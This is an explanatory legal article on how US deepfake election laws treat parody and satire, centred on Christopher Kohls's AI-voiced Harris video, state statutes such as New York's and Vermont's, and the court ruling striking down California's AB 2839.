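# Parody and Satire Exemptions in Deepfake Law, and Their Misuse

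## Parody, satire and deepfakes: the legal background

A deepfake is an image, recording or video, generated or altered by software, that resembles a real person or event and could pass as authentic. Many US states, the European Union and the large social media companies restrict deepfakes, and most of them have had to decide how to treat jokes. People who want to mock a politician use the same voice-cloning and image tools as people who want to deceive voters. A parody exemption is a provision that takes parody or satire wholly or partly out of a rule. If the exemption is too narrow, the rule suppresses political humour, but if it is too wide, deceivers can escape the rule by calling their fakes jokes.

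### The Harris campaign video

One video from the 2024 US presidential campaign raises most of these issues. On 26 July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who publishes political videos under the name "Mr Reagan", posted to X and YouTube an altered version of the advertisement Kamala Harris had just used to launch her candidacy. He kept the "Harris for President" branding and many of the visuals, but replaced the narration with an AI-generated imitation of Harris's voice. The voice calls Harris "the ultimate diversity hire", says Joe Biden "finally exposed his senility at the debate", and describes four years "under the tutelage of the ultimate deep state puppet". Kohls also removed images of Donald Trump and JD Vance, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk shares AI-faked video of Kamala Harris on X without disclaimer*.

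Kohls titled the post "Kamala Harris Campaign Ad PARODY", but the footage itself carried no disclaimer, as the Daily Dot pointed out. So when Elon Musk, the owner of X, shared the video the same day with the caption "This is amazing" and a laughing emoji, the label did not appear. Users could still find it by clicking through to Kohls's post, but Musk did not direct them there in his caption, Swenson (2024) noted in *Elon Musk shares video with AI-generated voice of Kamala Harris*.

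Musk's reach was far greater than Kohls's. Kohls had roughly 80,000 followers on X and 360,000 subscribers on YouTube, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024). Swenson put the views of Musk's post at 123 million, on X's own count, and a later version of the same report, ABC News' *A parody ad shared by Elon Musk clones Kamala Harris' voice*, gave 130 million. Neither figure shows how many people saw the video or watched it to the end. By late Sunday, 28 July, Musk had pinned Kohls's original post to his profile. Euronews (2024) reported that he also reposted the video with Kohls's caption and added that "parody is legal in America".

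That Sunday Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, wrote on X that "manipulating a voice in an 'ad' like this one should be illegal" and promised to sign a bill within weeks. On 17 September he signed two. AB 2839 restricted what people could distribute about elections, and AB 2655 placed duties on large online platforms. Newsom made it clear that he was targeting the video, writing "I just signed a bill to make this illegal" above his earlier post, according to TheBlaze. Kohls sued the same day. Musk reposted the video, this time calling it "this parody video", according to Shacknews' *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs election misinformation bill, banning deepfakes* (2024).

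### Parody, satire and the cues that realism removes

Parody is the imitation of a person's or work's recognisable style for comic effect or ridicule. This definition follows a dictionary entry that the US Supreme Court quoted in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music, Inc* (1994). The rap group 2 Live Crew had released a bawdy version of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman" after the song's publisher refused permission, and the publisher sued for copyright infringement. The Court held that a parody sold for profit could still be fair use, a defence that allows some borrowing without a licence. It sent the case back to the lower courts.

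Satire is broader than parody. It criticises people, institutions or society through humour, irony or exaggeration, and it need not imitate anything. The difference matters in copyright law because a parodist has to borrow from the thing mocked, whereas satire, in the Court's phrase, "can stand on its own two feet" and so needs some other justification for borrowing. The justices conceded that parody often overlaps with satire. Kohls's video is a fair example of both, since it imitates a campaign advertisement and a candidate's voice to attack the candidate. AB 2839 treated parody and satire alike.

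Other parts of *Campbell* bear more directly on deepfakes. The Court said the threshold question is "whether a parodic character may reasonably be perceived", and the joke's taste does not matter. It added in a footnote that 2 Live Crew had no duty to label the song, because "parody serves its goals whether labeled or not". Justice Anthony Kennedy agreed with the result but thought that courts should not resolve doubts in favour of "the self-proclaimed parodist", and warned against letting any commercial takeoff be "rationalized post hoc as a parody". However, *Campbell* was a copyright case, where the injury at issue is a lost sale, and it involved no claim that 2 Live Crew had made listeners believe Orbison sang the new words. The footnote on labels is therefore weaker authority for a work whose audience might mistake it for a genuine recording.

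The opinion also explains how parody works. The US Supreme Court wrote that parody's humour springs from "recognizable allusion to its object through distorted imitation", and that its art lies in the tension between a known original and its "parodic twin". The audience has to recognise the original and also notice the distortion. Older forms of parody make the distortion easy to notice. Cartoonists exaggerate their subjects' features. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Court wrote that cartoons had fixed Abraham Lincoln's gangling posture and Theodore Roosevelt's glasses and teeth in public memory with an effect that no photographer could have obtained. With an impressionist, the audience can see somebody else's face, as when Maya Rudolph plays Harris on the television show *Saturday Night Live*.

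The Washington Examiner's *Kamala Harris AI video creator sues California over Newsom deepfake law* contrasted Kohls's video with such performances and said that past political parodies had always used real people. That is not quite right. In Louisiana in 2022, a political action committee put a mayoral candidate's face onto an actor playing an underachieving high school student, though the scene was still staged and plainly fictional. A good voice clone laid over a candidate's real campaign footage removes both the visible performer and the exaggerated features. Viewers are left with the words and whatever surrounds the file, such as its title, the account name and the maker's reputation, all of which can be lost when someone downloads or reshares it. The words stay with the file, but they signal parody only to viewers who find them absurd coming from that speaker.

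### Bans, labelling duties and removal duties

Legislators have responded to deepfakes with three kinds of rule, and a parody exemption does a different job in each.

A ban makes it unlawful to distribute certain content. California's AB 2839 forbade anyone to distribute, knowingly and with malice, an election communication that showed a candidate doing or saying something they had not. The content had to be "materially deceptive" and reasonably likely to harm the candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. Several US states use the phrase "materially deceptive", which in California covered digitally created or altered media that "would falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record". The ban began 120 days before an election and, for content about election officials and voting equipment, lasted until 60 days after it. Any recipient of the content could sue for damages.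 Under a ban, a court decides after publication whether something was a joke, but a cautious speaker will try to predict that decision before publishing.

A labelling duty lets the speaker publish but requires a disclaimer on or beside the content saying that it is altered, AI-made or parody. Such a duty can stand alone, as in the EU's AI Act, which lightens it for evidently satirical works. It can also be part of a ban, as a safe harbour, a provision that protects a speaker who meets a stated condition. California's legislators chose this second form, allowing materially deceptive parody if it carried a disclaimer in a prescribed form. The judge described this as a safe harbour for satire and parody, but Kohls's lawyers maintain, on the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024) case page, that the legislature removed the parody exception and replaced it with a labelling requirement.

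A removal duty falls on the platform, a private company that has to decide whether a stranger's video is satire. According to X Corp.'s *Complaint* against the state, AB 2655 required large platforms to take down or label certain content about candidates, elected officials and election officials, and to run a reporting mechanism for it. Law professor Eric Goldman's *Court Enjoins California's Anti-"Political Deepfakes" Law (AB 2839) Because It's Unconstitutional Censorship*, which discusses both laws, points out that platforms would have had to accept takedown requests from anyone, unless the content already had the specified labelling. Unlike bans on speakers, removal duties also face an obstacle in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal statute that shields online services from liability for what their users post. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's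 *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) rested on the finding that AB 2655 violated Section 230.

### What the First Amendment allows

In the United States, all of these rules must comply with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech from government interference. The amendment does not bind private companies, so X can delete a video even if California cannot constitutionally ban it.

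Judges first ask whether a law is content-based, meaning that it applies to speech because of its subject or message. A law about false depictions of candidates plainly is. Courts presume such laws invalid and apply strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test, which requires the government to prove that the restriction serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. States can usually make a good case for the interest, since few judges doubt the importance of fair elections. The means are harder to defend because a challenger can nearly always propose a less restrictive alternative, such as a narrower law, a lawsuit under existing law, or counter-speech (publicly exposing the fake).

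States have often argued that lies deserve no protection, and the leading case on that argument is *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water district board, falsely claimed at a public meeting that he held the Congressional Medal of Honor. Federal prosecutors charged him under the Stolen Valor Act, which made that lie a crime. The US Supreme Court held the Act unconstitutional by six votes to three. Justice Kennedy, writing for four justices, found no general exception for false statements among the historic categories of speech that government may restrict because of its content, which include incitement, defamation, fraud, true threats and speech integral to criminal conduct.

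The other two votes came from Justices Stephen Breyer and Elena Kagan, who applied a less demanding test, intermediate scrutiny. Breyer reasoned that false statements of fact contribute less to debate than true ones. He suggested that a more finely tailored statute might survive, such as one that required proof of specific harm or covered only contexts where lies are likely to do damage. He also read the Act as reaching only statements that the speaker knew to be false and meant others to believe. No test commanded a majority, which matters for deepfake laws because a legislature that hopes to regulate fake election videos will prefer Breyer's reasoning. His reading of the Act would also exclude the sincere parodist, who does not intend to be believed. Even Justice Samuel Alito, who would have upheld the Act, wrote that in some areas "it is perilous to permit the state to be the arbiter of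 truth".

The exceptions for defamation and fraud are narrow. A public figure who sues for defamation must show that a false statement of fact damaged their reputation and that the speaker acted with "actual malice", which in American law means knowing the statement was false or recklessly disregarding whether it was. Fraud requires that somebody relied on the lie and was harmed as a result. Election deepfake laws tend to reach further, to content that might lose a candidate votes. California tried to fit AB 2839 into either exception, but the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected the attempt and struck down the law in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025).

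The main authority on ridicule is *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell*. In November 1983 *Hustler* printed a mock advertisement for Campari, whose real campaign had celebrities talk about their "first time" drinking the liqueur. In the parody, Jerry Falwell, a nationally known minister, recalled a drunken sexual encounter with his mother in an outhouse. Small print at the foot of the page read "ad parody -- not to be taken seriously". Falwell sued. The jury rejected his libel claim because nobody could reasonably have understood the page as describing actual facts, but it awarded him $100,000 in compensation for emotional distress, plus $50,000 in punitive damages from each of two defendants.

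The Supreme Court threw out the award without dissent. It held that public figures cannot recover for distress caused by a publication unless the publication also contains a false statement of fact made with actual malice. The justices refused to make an exception for outrageous material because jurors would punish whatever they disliked. They also held that a speaker's hatred of the target does not remove protection. Under this reasoning, Kohls's hope that his video would reduce Harris's chances of winning does not weaken his claim to protection.

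But *Hustler* protected a page that the jury found nobody believed, and the Court based its decision on that finding. Both sides in a deepfake case can quote the opinion, because the Court also called false statements of fact "particularly valueless" and said that counter-speech cannot easily repair the damage they do to a reputation.

Labelling duties raise the separate objection that they compel speech. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to silence it, and a mandatory disclaimer puts the state's words into the speaker's work. Courts are more tolerant of required notices in commercial speech, such as product advertising, but even there, under *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), the government must prove that a notice is neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome. Parody is usually not commercial speech. A prominent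 notice explaining the joke can also burden a parodist by spoiling it.

### Parody that some viewers believe

Under a definition like California's, a video that no reasonable person would take for an authentic record is not materially deceptive, so the ban does not cover it even without a parody provision. The provision therefore matters only for parody that a reasonable person might believe, which is also the kind of material legislators wanted to ban. Exempting all of it would protect convincing fakes whose makers call them jokes, but exempting none of it would expose satirists to liability when their imitation is too good or their audience is less alert than expected.

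It is not obvious where the Harris video falls, and informed people disagreed about it within days. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, thought most people would not believe the voice was Harris's, though he added that the words were "that much more powerful" for being in her voice. Rob Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, was certain most viewers would not assume it was a joke, because it fed into things people were already hearing about Harris. Kohls argued it was obviously parody, with or without a label. None of the three offered evidence about actual viewers.

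Even if Farid is right about most people, the video could still have misled many others. If 1% of its 130 million views came from people who thought it was real, that would be 1.3 million views, and a reasonable-person test would disregard all of them. People who found the video on Kohls's channel saw the word "PARODY" in the title, while those who found it through Musk's first post saw a laughing emoji.

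## How parody exemptions are worded in US election laws

No federal law yet regulates deepfakes in political advertising, so how the law treats a believable parody depends on the state. In June 2026 the National Conference of State Legislatures counted 31 states with election deepfake laws. Of these, 28 require a disclaimer, and the other three (Maryland, Minnesota and Texas) prohibit certain deepfakes even with a disclaimer, according to the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle to keep up* (2026). The total includes California and Hawaii, where courts have permanently blocked the laws, so Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026) put the number in effect in August at 29. A federal judge then barred Montana from enforcing its law against one former legislator and a political committee, according to Lutey's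 *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* (2026).

Other trackers give slightly different totals. Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of US politics, counts 33 states (Ryan, 2026, *49 states have passed at least one deepfake law since 2019*). One of the extra states is Massachusetts, whose law expired in February 2025. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* also counts 31 but lists Oregon as a fourth state with a ban. The number is still growing. Maine, Vermont, Tennessee, Maryland and Louisiana all enacted laws in the first half of 2026, according to Public Citizen's *Tracker*.

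Powers Gardner and Cleland (2026), in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*, complain of a legislative reflex to "define the technology, then ban it". Their complaint fits the three bans better than the much more numerous labelling laws.

The number of these 31 states that exempt parody is harder to establish. MultiState reports that the laws "frequently" exempt satire but gives no number, and Public Citizen tracks each bill's progress but not its exemptions. Wiley Rein's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a law firm's guide for advertisers, says that states generally permit deepfakes in satire and parody. This is a fair summary, but states grant the permission in different ways, and some allow parodists much less than others.

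### The drafting choices

New York and Vermont have full exemptions. Section 14-106 of New York's Election Law requires anyone who knowingly distributes a political communication containing materially deceptive media to label it as manipulated. The requirement does not apply to "materially deceptive media that constitutes satire or parody". Vermont's *An act relating to the use of synthetic media in elections* (2026), signed by the governor on 5 March, requires a label during the 90 days before an election. It exempts anyone who "produces or distributes" deceptive synthetic media "constituting satire or parody". Rhode Island's 2025 bill, which became law that July, also exempted satire or parody, according to R Street Institute's *Update on 2025 State Legislation to Regulate Election Deepfakes*.

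Both the New York and the Vermont clauses presuppose that a work can be deceptive and still be parody.

An exemption can instead depend on a disclaimer. California's AB 2839, now struck down, exempted parody only if it carried a label. A state that requires labels on all deceptive election media and has no parody clause puts parodists in much the same position. Idaho banned manipulated audio and video in campaign material but made a label an affirmative defence, which the accused has to raise. That defence is available whether the material was meant as parody or meant to deceive.

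Texas has no parody clause, so whether its law covers a parody depends on its definition of a deepfake, which is a video "created with the intent to deceive" that appears to show a real person doing something that did not happen. Larkin (2025), in *Regulating Election Deepfakes*, compared the definitions in the 18 state laws that existed at the time and found that most used some version of the reasonable-viewer test. In Alabama, for example, the media must make a reasonable viewer or listener "incorrectly believe" that the depicted person did or said what it shows. Definitions like this exclude obvious parody even without an exemption.

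Some definitions don't exclude jokes as well. An alternative branch of Delaware's covers synthetic media that gives a reasonable person "a fundamentally different understanding or impression" of someone's speech or conduct than the unaltered original would. Taken literally, that includes much successful parody, because parodists try to change the impression the original leaves. Vermont's Senate passed nearly the same wording in its 2025 version of the state's bill, but the final act omits it. Wisconsin's law, as Larkin quotes it, covers any "audio or visual communication intended to influence voting that contains synthetic media". It doesn't require that anyone find the communication believable, so being absurd doesn't exclude a clip from the definition.

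Legislators have also written exemptions for broadcasters and news outlets. Where these are the only exemptions, a television station may safely show a parody that its maker could not lawfully post. Stations have a particular reason to want this protection because federal rules on equal time and censorship require them to air candidates' advertisements. The Vermont Association of Broadcasters' *What you need to know about use of deceptive fraudulent synthetic media* (2026) tells members to advise a candidate to add a missing label, but says they will not be liable if the candidate refuses. New York's protection for paid broadcasts is narrower because the station must show that its disclaimer requirements match the law's and that it gave them to the buyer.

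The news exceptions in both states cover reports about a suspect video only if the outlet acknowledges doubts about its authenticity. A comedy programme that played the same clip for laughs would have to rely on the parody clause.

The table compares the two full exemptions with the laws of Texas and Maryland, both of which prohibit deepfakes that a label cannot save.

| | New York | Vermont | Texas | Maryland |
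|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct covered | Distributing a political communication with unlabelled materially deceptive media | Distributing unlabelled synthetic media that realistically represents a candidate and injures their reputation, or that gives voters materially false information to sway an election | Creating a deepfake video and causing its publication | Creating, using or spreading a realistic deepfake to produce materially false information, with actual or intended harm to a voter, potential voter or ballot petition |
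| Time window | None | 90 days before an election | 30 days before an election | None |
| State of mind | Actual knowledge that the media is deceptive | Knowledge that the media is deceptive | Intent to deceive | Knowledge or recklessness, plus an intent such as influencing a vote |
| Who may sue | The depicted candidate | The depicted candidate, a State's Attorney or the Attorney General | Prosecutors | Only the state |
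| Penalty | Court order against distribution, plus costs and lawyers' fees | Fine of up to $1,000, or up to $15,000 in aggravated cases; court order | Criminal misdemeanour | Fine of up to $5,000, up to five years in prison, or both |
| Treatment of parody | Full exemption for the media | Full exemption for people who produce or distribute it | Depends on whether the maker intended to deceive | A label is no defence; the purpose and the falsity of the information matter |

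The severity of a law's penalties has no simple relationship to how well it protects parody. Maryland has by far the heaviest penalties of the four, but its prosecutors also have the most to prove. According to the Kansas Press Association, the state must show actual or intended harm in addition to showing that voters were misled about a candidate, and the legislature did not define harm.

### Purpose or audience

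The New York and Vermont laws do not define satire or parody. A judge could borrow the dictionary definition of parody that the Supreme Court used in *Campbell*, but that was a copyright case and does not settle whether a work still counts as parody when some people miss the joke. The term could cover any work whose maker was imitating somebody in order to ridicule them, or only works that an ordinary viewer can recognize as parody.

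A dispute in New York in May 2026 shows how far apart these readings are. The campaign of Bruce Blakeman, the Republican nominee for governor, posted an AI-generated cartoon in the style of *South Park*. It showed Governor Kathy Hochul and Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York City, defending high energy costs at an angry town hall. The cartoon used clones of their voices for lines neither had said, including one in which Mamdani's character called higher utility costs "actually a good thing". The original post had no disclaimer. When a reporter asked about this, a campaign spokesperson said the video "is satire and requires no legal disclaimer", and the campaign then added a "Made with AI" tag to the post but not to the video, according to City & State's *Hochul said what???* (2026).

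Sarah Steiner, an election lawyer, told City & State that a campaign cannot simply put the word parody on something controversial. In Steiner's view, an average viewer could reasonably take the soundtrack for real recordings set to a cartoon, and a video that only discerning people can see through is misleading, "forget whether we're calling it satire or not". This is a reasonable view of what voters deserve, but it is difficult to apply to the New York statute, because the exemption covers media that has already been found indistinguishable from reality to a reasonable person. If that finding also ruled out satire, the exemption would never apply.

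A court could consider the audience without making the clause meaningless. It could ask, as the Supreme Court did in *Campbell*, whether a reasonable viewer would perceive the mockery, without also asking whether that viewer would know the words were invented. This test would protect the Blakeman cartoon, because viewers could hardly miss that it was ridiculing two politicians, even if some of them thought the voices were authentic. It would give less protection to a serious, plausible recording whose maker later said it was a joke. No court has yet interpreted the New York provision, so this is a guess about how a judge might proceed.

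Other states make the choice in their definitions. Arizona's law, like Texas's, refers to the maker's purpose. It covers digital impersonations created "with the intention to deceive" or to lead reasonable people to believe they are authentic. Indiana's refers to the audience, and covers altered recordings where a reasonable person "would be unable to recognize that the recording has been altered". A purpose test protects sincere parodists whose audience is gullible, but it requires courts to determine what the maker intended. Courts can avoid that inquiry with an audience test, but comedians may then be liable if their imitations are too convincing.

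### Who has to prove it

In New York a candidate who sues must establish "the use of materially deceptive media by clear and convincing evidence". This is a higher standard than the usual civil one, which requires only that a claim be more likely true than not. But the legislature did not specify who must prove whether the media is satire. American courts often require the person who relies on a statutory exception to prove that it applies, in which case the comedian would have to prove that the work is satire. A judge worried about the First Amendment might instead require the candidate to prove that it is not.

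The high standard may also matter less than it appears to, because these cases are urgent. New York gives them priority in the court calendar, and before an election a judge must grant preliminary relief if the candidate is more likely than not to succeed and a workable remedy exists. A parodist who lost at that stage and won after polling day would gain little, because the election would be over.

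Texas makes intent to deceive part of the offence, so the prosecutor must prove it beyond reasonable doubt. In Idaho, labelling is an affirmative defence, so the accused must produce evidence that the content was labelled.

Vermont's act does not specify who must prove whether a work is parody. Before any trial, the Attorney General or a State's Attorney who has reason to believe that someone has violated the election chapter may demand documents and written answers under oath. The recipient can ask a court for relief, but a satirist whose work is fully exempt might still have to explain it to a prosecutor. The official notice must state that a knowing and intentional violation is subject to criminal prosecution.

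### People who repost

Most people who saw the Harris video did not get it from the man who made it, so the rules for people who share a parody matter. Labelling duties generally apply to them. New York's duty applies to anyone who "distributes or publishes" a covered communication, and according to Mondaq's *NY law amended to restrict AI deceptive practices in elections*, it covers campaign material "whether being published or republished".

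In both New York and Vermont, the labelling duty applies only to people who know that the media is deceptive, so those who repost a fake because they believe it have no duty to label it. New York's law makes this less clear by letting candidates sue a distributor who "knew or should have known", which is a looser standard. The parody clause therefore matters mainly for people who know that a clip is fake and pass it on.

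The Vermont Senate's 2025 version of the bill exempted only "a person that produces" satire or parody, which left people who shared it unprotected. The final act added "or distributes". New York's exemption also covers people who share satire, because it applies to the media rather than the person.

Neither clause settles whether a parody stays exempt once it loses its context. If a video is recognisable as parody mainly from its title, and someone who knows this reposts it without the title and with the caption "Listen to what she just admitted", a court would have to decide whether the file still "constitutes" satire. If the test is the maker's purpose, it does, and the exemption also protects the person who reposted it. If the test is how the audience perceives the video, the same file can gain and lose protection as it moves between accounts.

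Platforms have their own exceptions. Vermont exempts online services for any content their users provide. New York's exception covers only "initial dissemination" of someone else's content, and the legislature did not explain what happens after that. The New York law still preserves whatever immunity platforms have under Section 230.

At least one New York legislator has sought a stricter rule. A bill listed on the New York State Senate's website as *An act to amend the election law, in relation to political communication* would have replaced the labelling duty with a ban on distribution and removed the requirement of actual knowledge. People who repost a fake in good faith would have lost their main protection. The labelling duty remains in place so far, and Public Citizen marks all the New York bills it lists from 2025 and 2026 as having failed in June 2026.

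### An example under two laws

Suppose a comedian clones the voice of a candidate for governor and makes it read a platform that promises to abolish Tuesdays. The comedian lays the voice over real campaign footage, so the result is a video, the only medium Texas's law covers. The comedian posts it 20 days before the election as "My Real Platform (Parody)". A fan who understands the joke downloads the file and reposts it without the title.

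In Vermont the video falls within the 90-day window, and the comedian knows that it is fake. The law also requires that it appear to a reasonable person to be "a realistic representation" of the candidate. Under the Senate's earlier wording, "an authentic recording", the video would almost certainly not have qualified, because few people would believe in the ponies. The final wording is less clear. The face is genuine and the voice sounds genuine, so a court could call the representation realistic even if nobody believed the words. If the video also injured the candidate's reputation, the comedian would need either a label or the parody exemption. The exemption should apply, because the clip imitates a candidate to ridicule them, and the added words "or distributes" should protect the fan too.

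In Texas, the video falls within the 30-day window, but the prosecutor has to show that the comedian made it with intent to deceive. The script and title are strong evidence against that. The fan has an even simpler defence, because the offence requires a person to both create the video and cause its publication.

Now suppose the voice promises to close the state's rural hospitals, which the comedian intends as an exaggeration of the candidate's spending record. Vermont's exemption might still cover the comedian, but the law does not define satire, so the court would have to decide whether an unlikely but believable promise counts as ridicule. The fan's bare repost would be harder to defend, and without a label it could bring a fine of up to $1,000. A Texas jury could infer deceptive intent from the plausible script, though the title would still count in the comedian's favour. The Texas offence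 would still not cover the fan, even if they reposted the clip to make voters believe it.

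## The required parody label: California's law and why it was struck down

California's AB 2839 allowed a believable parody only if it carried a label. Judge John A. Mendez, of the federal court for the Eastern District of California, provisionally blocked nearly all of the law in October 2024, two weeks after Christopher Kohls asked him to, and held it unconstitutional on 29 August 2025. By then The Babylon Bee, a satirical website, and Kelly Chang Rickert, a Californian blogger, had also sued, and Mendez had combined their case with Kohls's.

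### What AB 2839 prohibited

The ban applied not only to paid advertising but to any public communication about a candidate, a ballot measure, voting or the counting of votes, including an ordinary post on X. The content had to be materially deceptive to a reasonable person, and small edits, such as a change in brightness, did not count.

The ban covered a fake of a candidate only if it was likely to harm the candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. It covered a fake of an election official, an elected official or voting equipment only if the fake was "reasonably likely" to undermine confidence in the result. Neither test required proof that the harm had occurred. The ban began 120 days before an election and, for fakes of election officials and voting equipment, continued for 60 days afterwards. The state's lawyers were inconsistent about whether this extension also covered fakes of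 elected officials, such as a sitting governor.

The speaker had to act knowingly and with malice, in the same sense as in defamation law. The Attorney General of California's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2025) presented this requirement as protection for people who share a fake by mistake. It does not protect parodists, because they always know that the candidate never spoke the words.

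Candidates, campaign committees and election officials could sue, and so could any "recipient", meaning anyone who had seen or heard the file. They could seek a court order, damages and lawyers' fees, even from someone who had only republished the content. They had to prove the violation by clear and convincing evidence, as New York also requires.

### The label and the earlier exemption

To qualify for the parody safe harbour, the maker had to state that the image, audio or video "has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody". In a video, this text had to stay on screen throughout, in letters no smaller than the largest other text in the picture. A parody of a campaign advertisement is likely to show a slogan or a candidate's name in large type, so the label would have to be at least as large. Kohls said that on his Harris video the label would have filled the frame. AB 2839 also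 prohibited anyone from removing the label or knowingly reposting the content without it.

Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute say that legislators replaced the bill's original parody exception with the label requirement "in coordination with Newsom's office", while the state's lawyers described the requirement as an additional protection for satire. According to the docket of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California, the plaintiffs filed an amended Senate text, the bill's history and several committee reports as exhibits.

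Mendez did not settle the matter in either ruling. The allegation about the governor's office is of some political interest because Newsom had promised to outlaw the Harris video, but it rests on the word of Kohls's lawyers and doesn't affect what the final text meant.

### The October 2024 injunction and audio

AB 2839 took effect as soon as Newsom signed it, seven weeks before the presidential election, so Mendez ruled quickly and without a hearing. He found that Kohls would probably win, mainly because counter-speech was a less restrictive way to deal with such videos. He called most of the law "a hammer instead of a scalpel". Newsom's spokesman, Izzy Gardon, replied that satire "remains alive and well in California" (Fortune, 2024).

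In this first ruling, Mendez objected to the label largely because of its size. He found that text filling the screen would drown out the parodist's message, and that the requirement would fail even under the more lenient tests the state preferred. He also wrote that labelling requirements, "if narrowly tailored enough, could pass constitutional muster".

The order left one provision of AB 2839 in force, which required audio-only content to include a spoken disclosure at the beginning and end, and every two minutes in between. Neither side had explicitly raised this rule, but the US District Court for the Eastern District of California found it "reasonable and not unduly burdensome" on its face.

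It is unclear what this exception achieved. The spoken disclosure was a condition of the safe harbours, which matter only to people the ban would otherwise cover. With the ban blocked, the maker of an unlabelled audio parody had arguably broken no rule the state could enforce. The exception also fits poorly with the idea that labels spoil jokes, since a listener who hears at the outset that a recording is fake is less likely to be fooled than a viewer who might overlook a caption.

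Mendez withdrew the exception in August 2025, but for a different reason. The audio rule appeared in the part of the law about candidates who fake their own words, so he held that it unfairly singled out particular speakers. He did not reconsider whether a spoken notice was too burdensome.

### Why the ban failed

Both sides agreed that AB 2839 was content-based and had to survive strict scrutiny. Mendez also held that it discriminated by viewpoint, because it punished fakes that harmed a candidate or weakened confidence in an election but not flattering or reassuring ones. This reading is open to some doubt, since the text referred to harm to "a candidate", and a fake that helps one candidate may well hurt a rival's prospects.

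The finding of viewpoint discrimination gave Mendez an answer to the state's defense of the law. Under *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a person who challenges a whole law on free speech grounds must normally show that its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. California's Attorney General listed many applications that had nothing to do with satire, including defamatory videos, foreign propaganda and robocalls that tell people not to vote. Mendez answered that viewpoint discrimination makes a law invalid in every application, so he didn't need to weigh them, though he thought the state would lose that test too. This step is one of the more contestable in the ruling, because ordinary defamation law is one-sided in a similar way, since nobody can sue over a lie that only improves their reputation.

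He also found that the law discriminated between speakers. Candidates could publish deepfakes of themselves with a label. Broadcasters could also publish deepfakes with a label, and neither broadcasters nor websites had to pay damages. Other speakers "such as Plaintiffs", he wrote, were "categorically barred". That overstates the difference, because satirists could also use a label. Only people who faked somebody else without any satirical purpose lacked that option.

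The state argued that much of what AB 2839 covered was defamation or fraud. Mendez found that, unlike defamation law, it required only a likelihood of harm and counted harm to electoral prospects as well as reputation. He also found that, unlike fraud law, it did not require that anyone had relied on the fake or been harmed by it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which supported the state, compared the law to bans on impersonating officials but conceded that AB 2839 "sweeps more broadly".

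Mendez thought AB 2839 departed most from these older categories in who could sue. A defamation claim belongs to the person whose reputation has suffered, but AB 2839 let any viewer sue, so anyone who watched the Harris video could have become a plaintiff. He saw a "real risk" of malicious lawsuits that would discourage lawful speech. Satirists would have been particularly exposed, since a successful political joke usually reaches many people who dislike it.

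The US District Court for the Eastern District of California agreed with the state that protecting elections is a compelling interest and that political deepfakes threaten it. Judge Mendez cited the robocalls that imitated Joe Biden's voice before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024 and urged Democrats not to vote. He also relied on the state's expert, who testified that deepfakes can confuse people into staying at home and weaken their trust in election results.

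But under strict scrutiny the state also had to show that nothing less restrictive would work, and Mendez thought several alternatives might. Legislators could have limited the law to false statements about when, where or how to vote, or to speech that actually interfered with voters or intimidated them. They could have let only the injured candidate sue. People could already sue for defamation, invasion of privacy and copyright infringement, and the state could fund public education about AI. Most of these alternatives would have covered the Biden robocalls, or something similar, without restricting the Harris video.

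California's best reply was that counter-speech is not enough to counteract deepfakes. Its expert testified that deepfakes are "sticky", meaning they continue to influence people who have learned they are fake. They also spread faster than corrections and circulate in private groups that officials cannot see. The state's lawyers added that defamation law does not help when a deepfake is about a voting machine, because a machine has no reputation to defend.

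The plaintiffs' expert responded that two tools on X, Community Notes (crowd-written corrections) and the chatbot Grok, were already "scalable solutions". Mendez preferred this evidence. It shows that a platform had adopted the tools, not that voters see a correction in time, but the state had the burden of proof.

The stickiness argument also conflicted with the state's own label requirement. California's Attorney General argued that labelling or debunking a political deepfake "cannot undo the harm", yet defended a safe harbour that allowed deepfakes labelled as satire. The state could have answered that a label attached from the start works better than a later correction. But that answer would also support a law that let people publish any deepfake with a label, which is less restrictive than a ban.

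Mendez separately held that AB 2839 was unconstitutionally vague. He gave the example of a satirical video in which a candidate calls for open borders. The video might please the candidate's supporters and alienate others, so whether it was likely to "harm" the candidate's prospects would depend on who saw it. This objection applies to the harms named in the law, not to its definition of deceptive media. A legislature could avoid it by dropping the references to electoral prospects and confidence in elections.

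### Whether the law covered parody

The state's main answer to the satirists was that AB 2839 hardly affected them. It argued that a reasonable viewer knows a *Saturday Night Live* sketch or a video from the satirical newspaper The Onion isn't real, so neither would be materially deceptive. The state's lawyers gave other examples, including Donald Trump's face on Superman's body and Newsom taking the first step on the moon. They said the definition followed defamation law, in which a court asks whether a hypothetical reasonable reader could be misled, not whether some actual readers were. On this view, the label was optional, and people with borderline material could use it for reassurance.

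This reading of the definition is sensible, but the state had already weakened the case for it. At the preliminary stage, its lawyers told Mendez that a voter who came across the Harris video could have concluded "that it was real". When Mendez asked at the August 2025 hearing whether AB 2839 covered that video, the state's lawyer took no position.

Mendez relied on both statements. He held that the law applied to the plaintiffs' videos because ordinary people had mistaken them for authentic recordings. This reasoning is somewhat weak, because the definition covered content that would falsely appear authentic "to a reasonable person", and he left out the reasonable person when he quoted it and applied it to the videos. Some viewers may be fooled by a video that would not fool a reasonable one, so proof that people made the mistake does not establish that the videos met the definition. The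 state's first concession, that "a voter" could have believed the video, has the same ambiguity.

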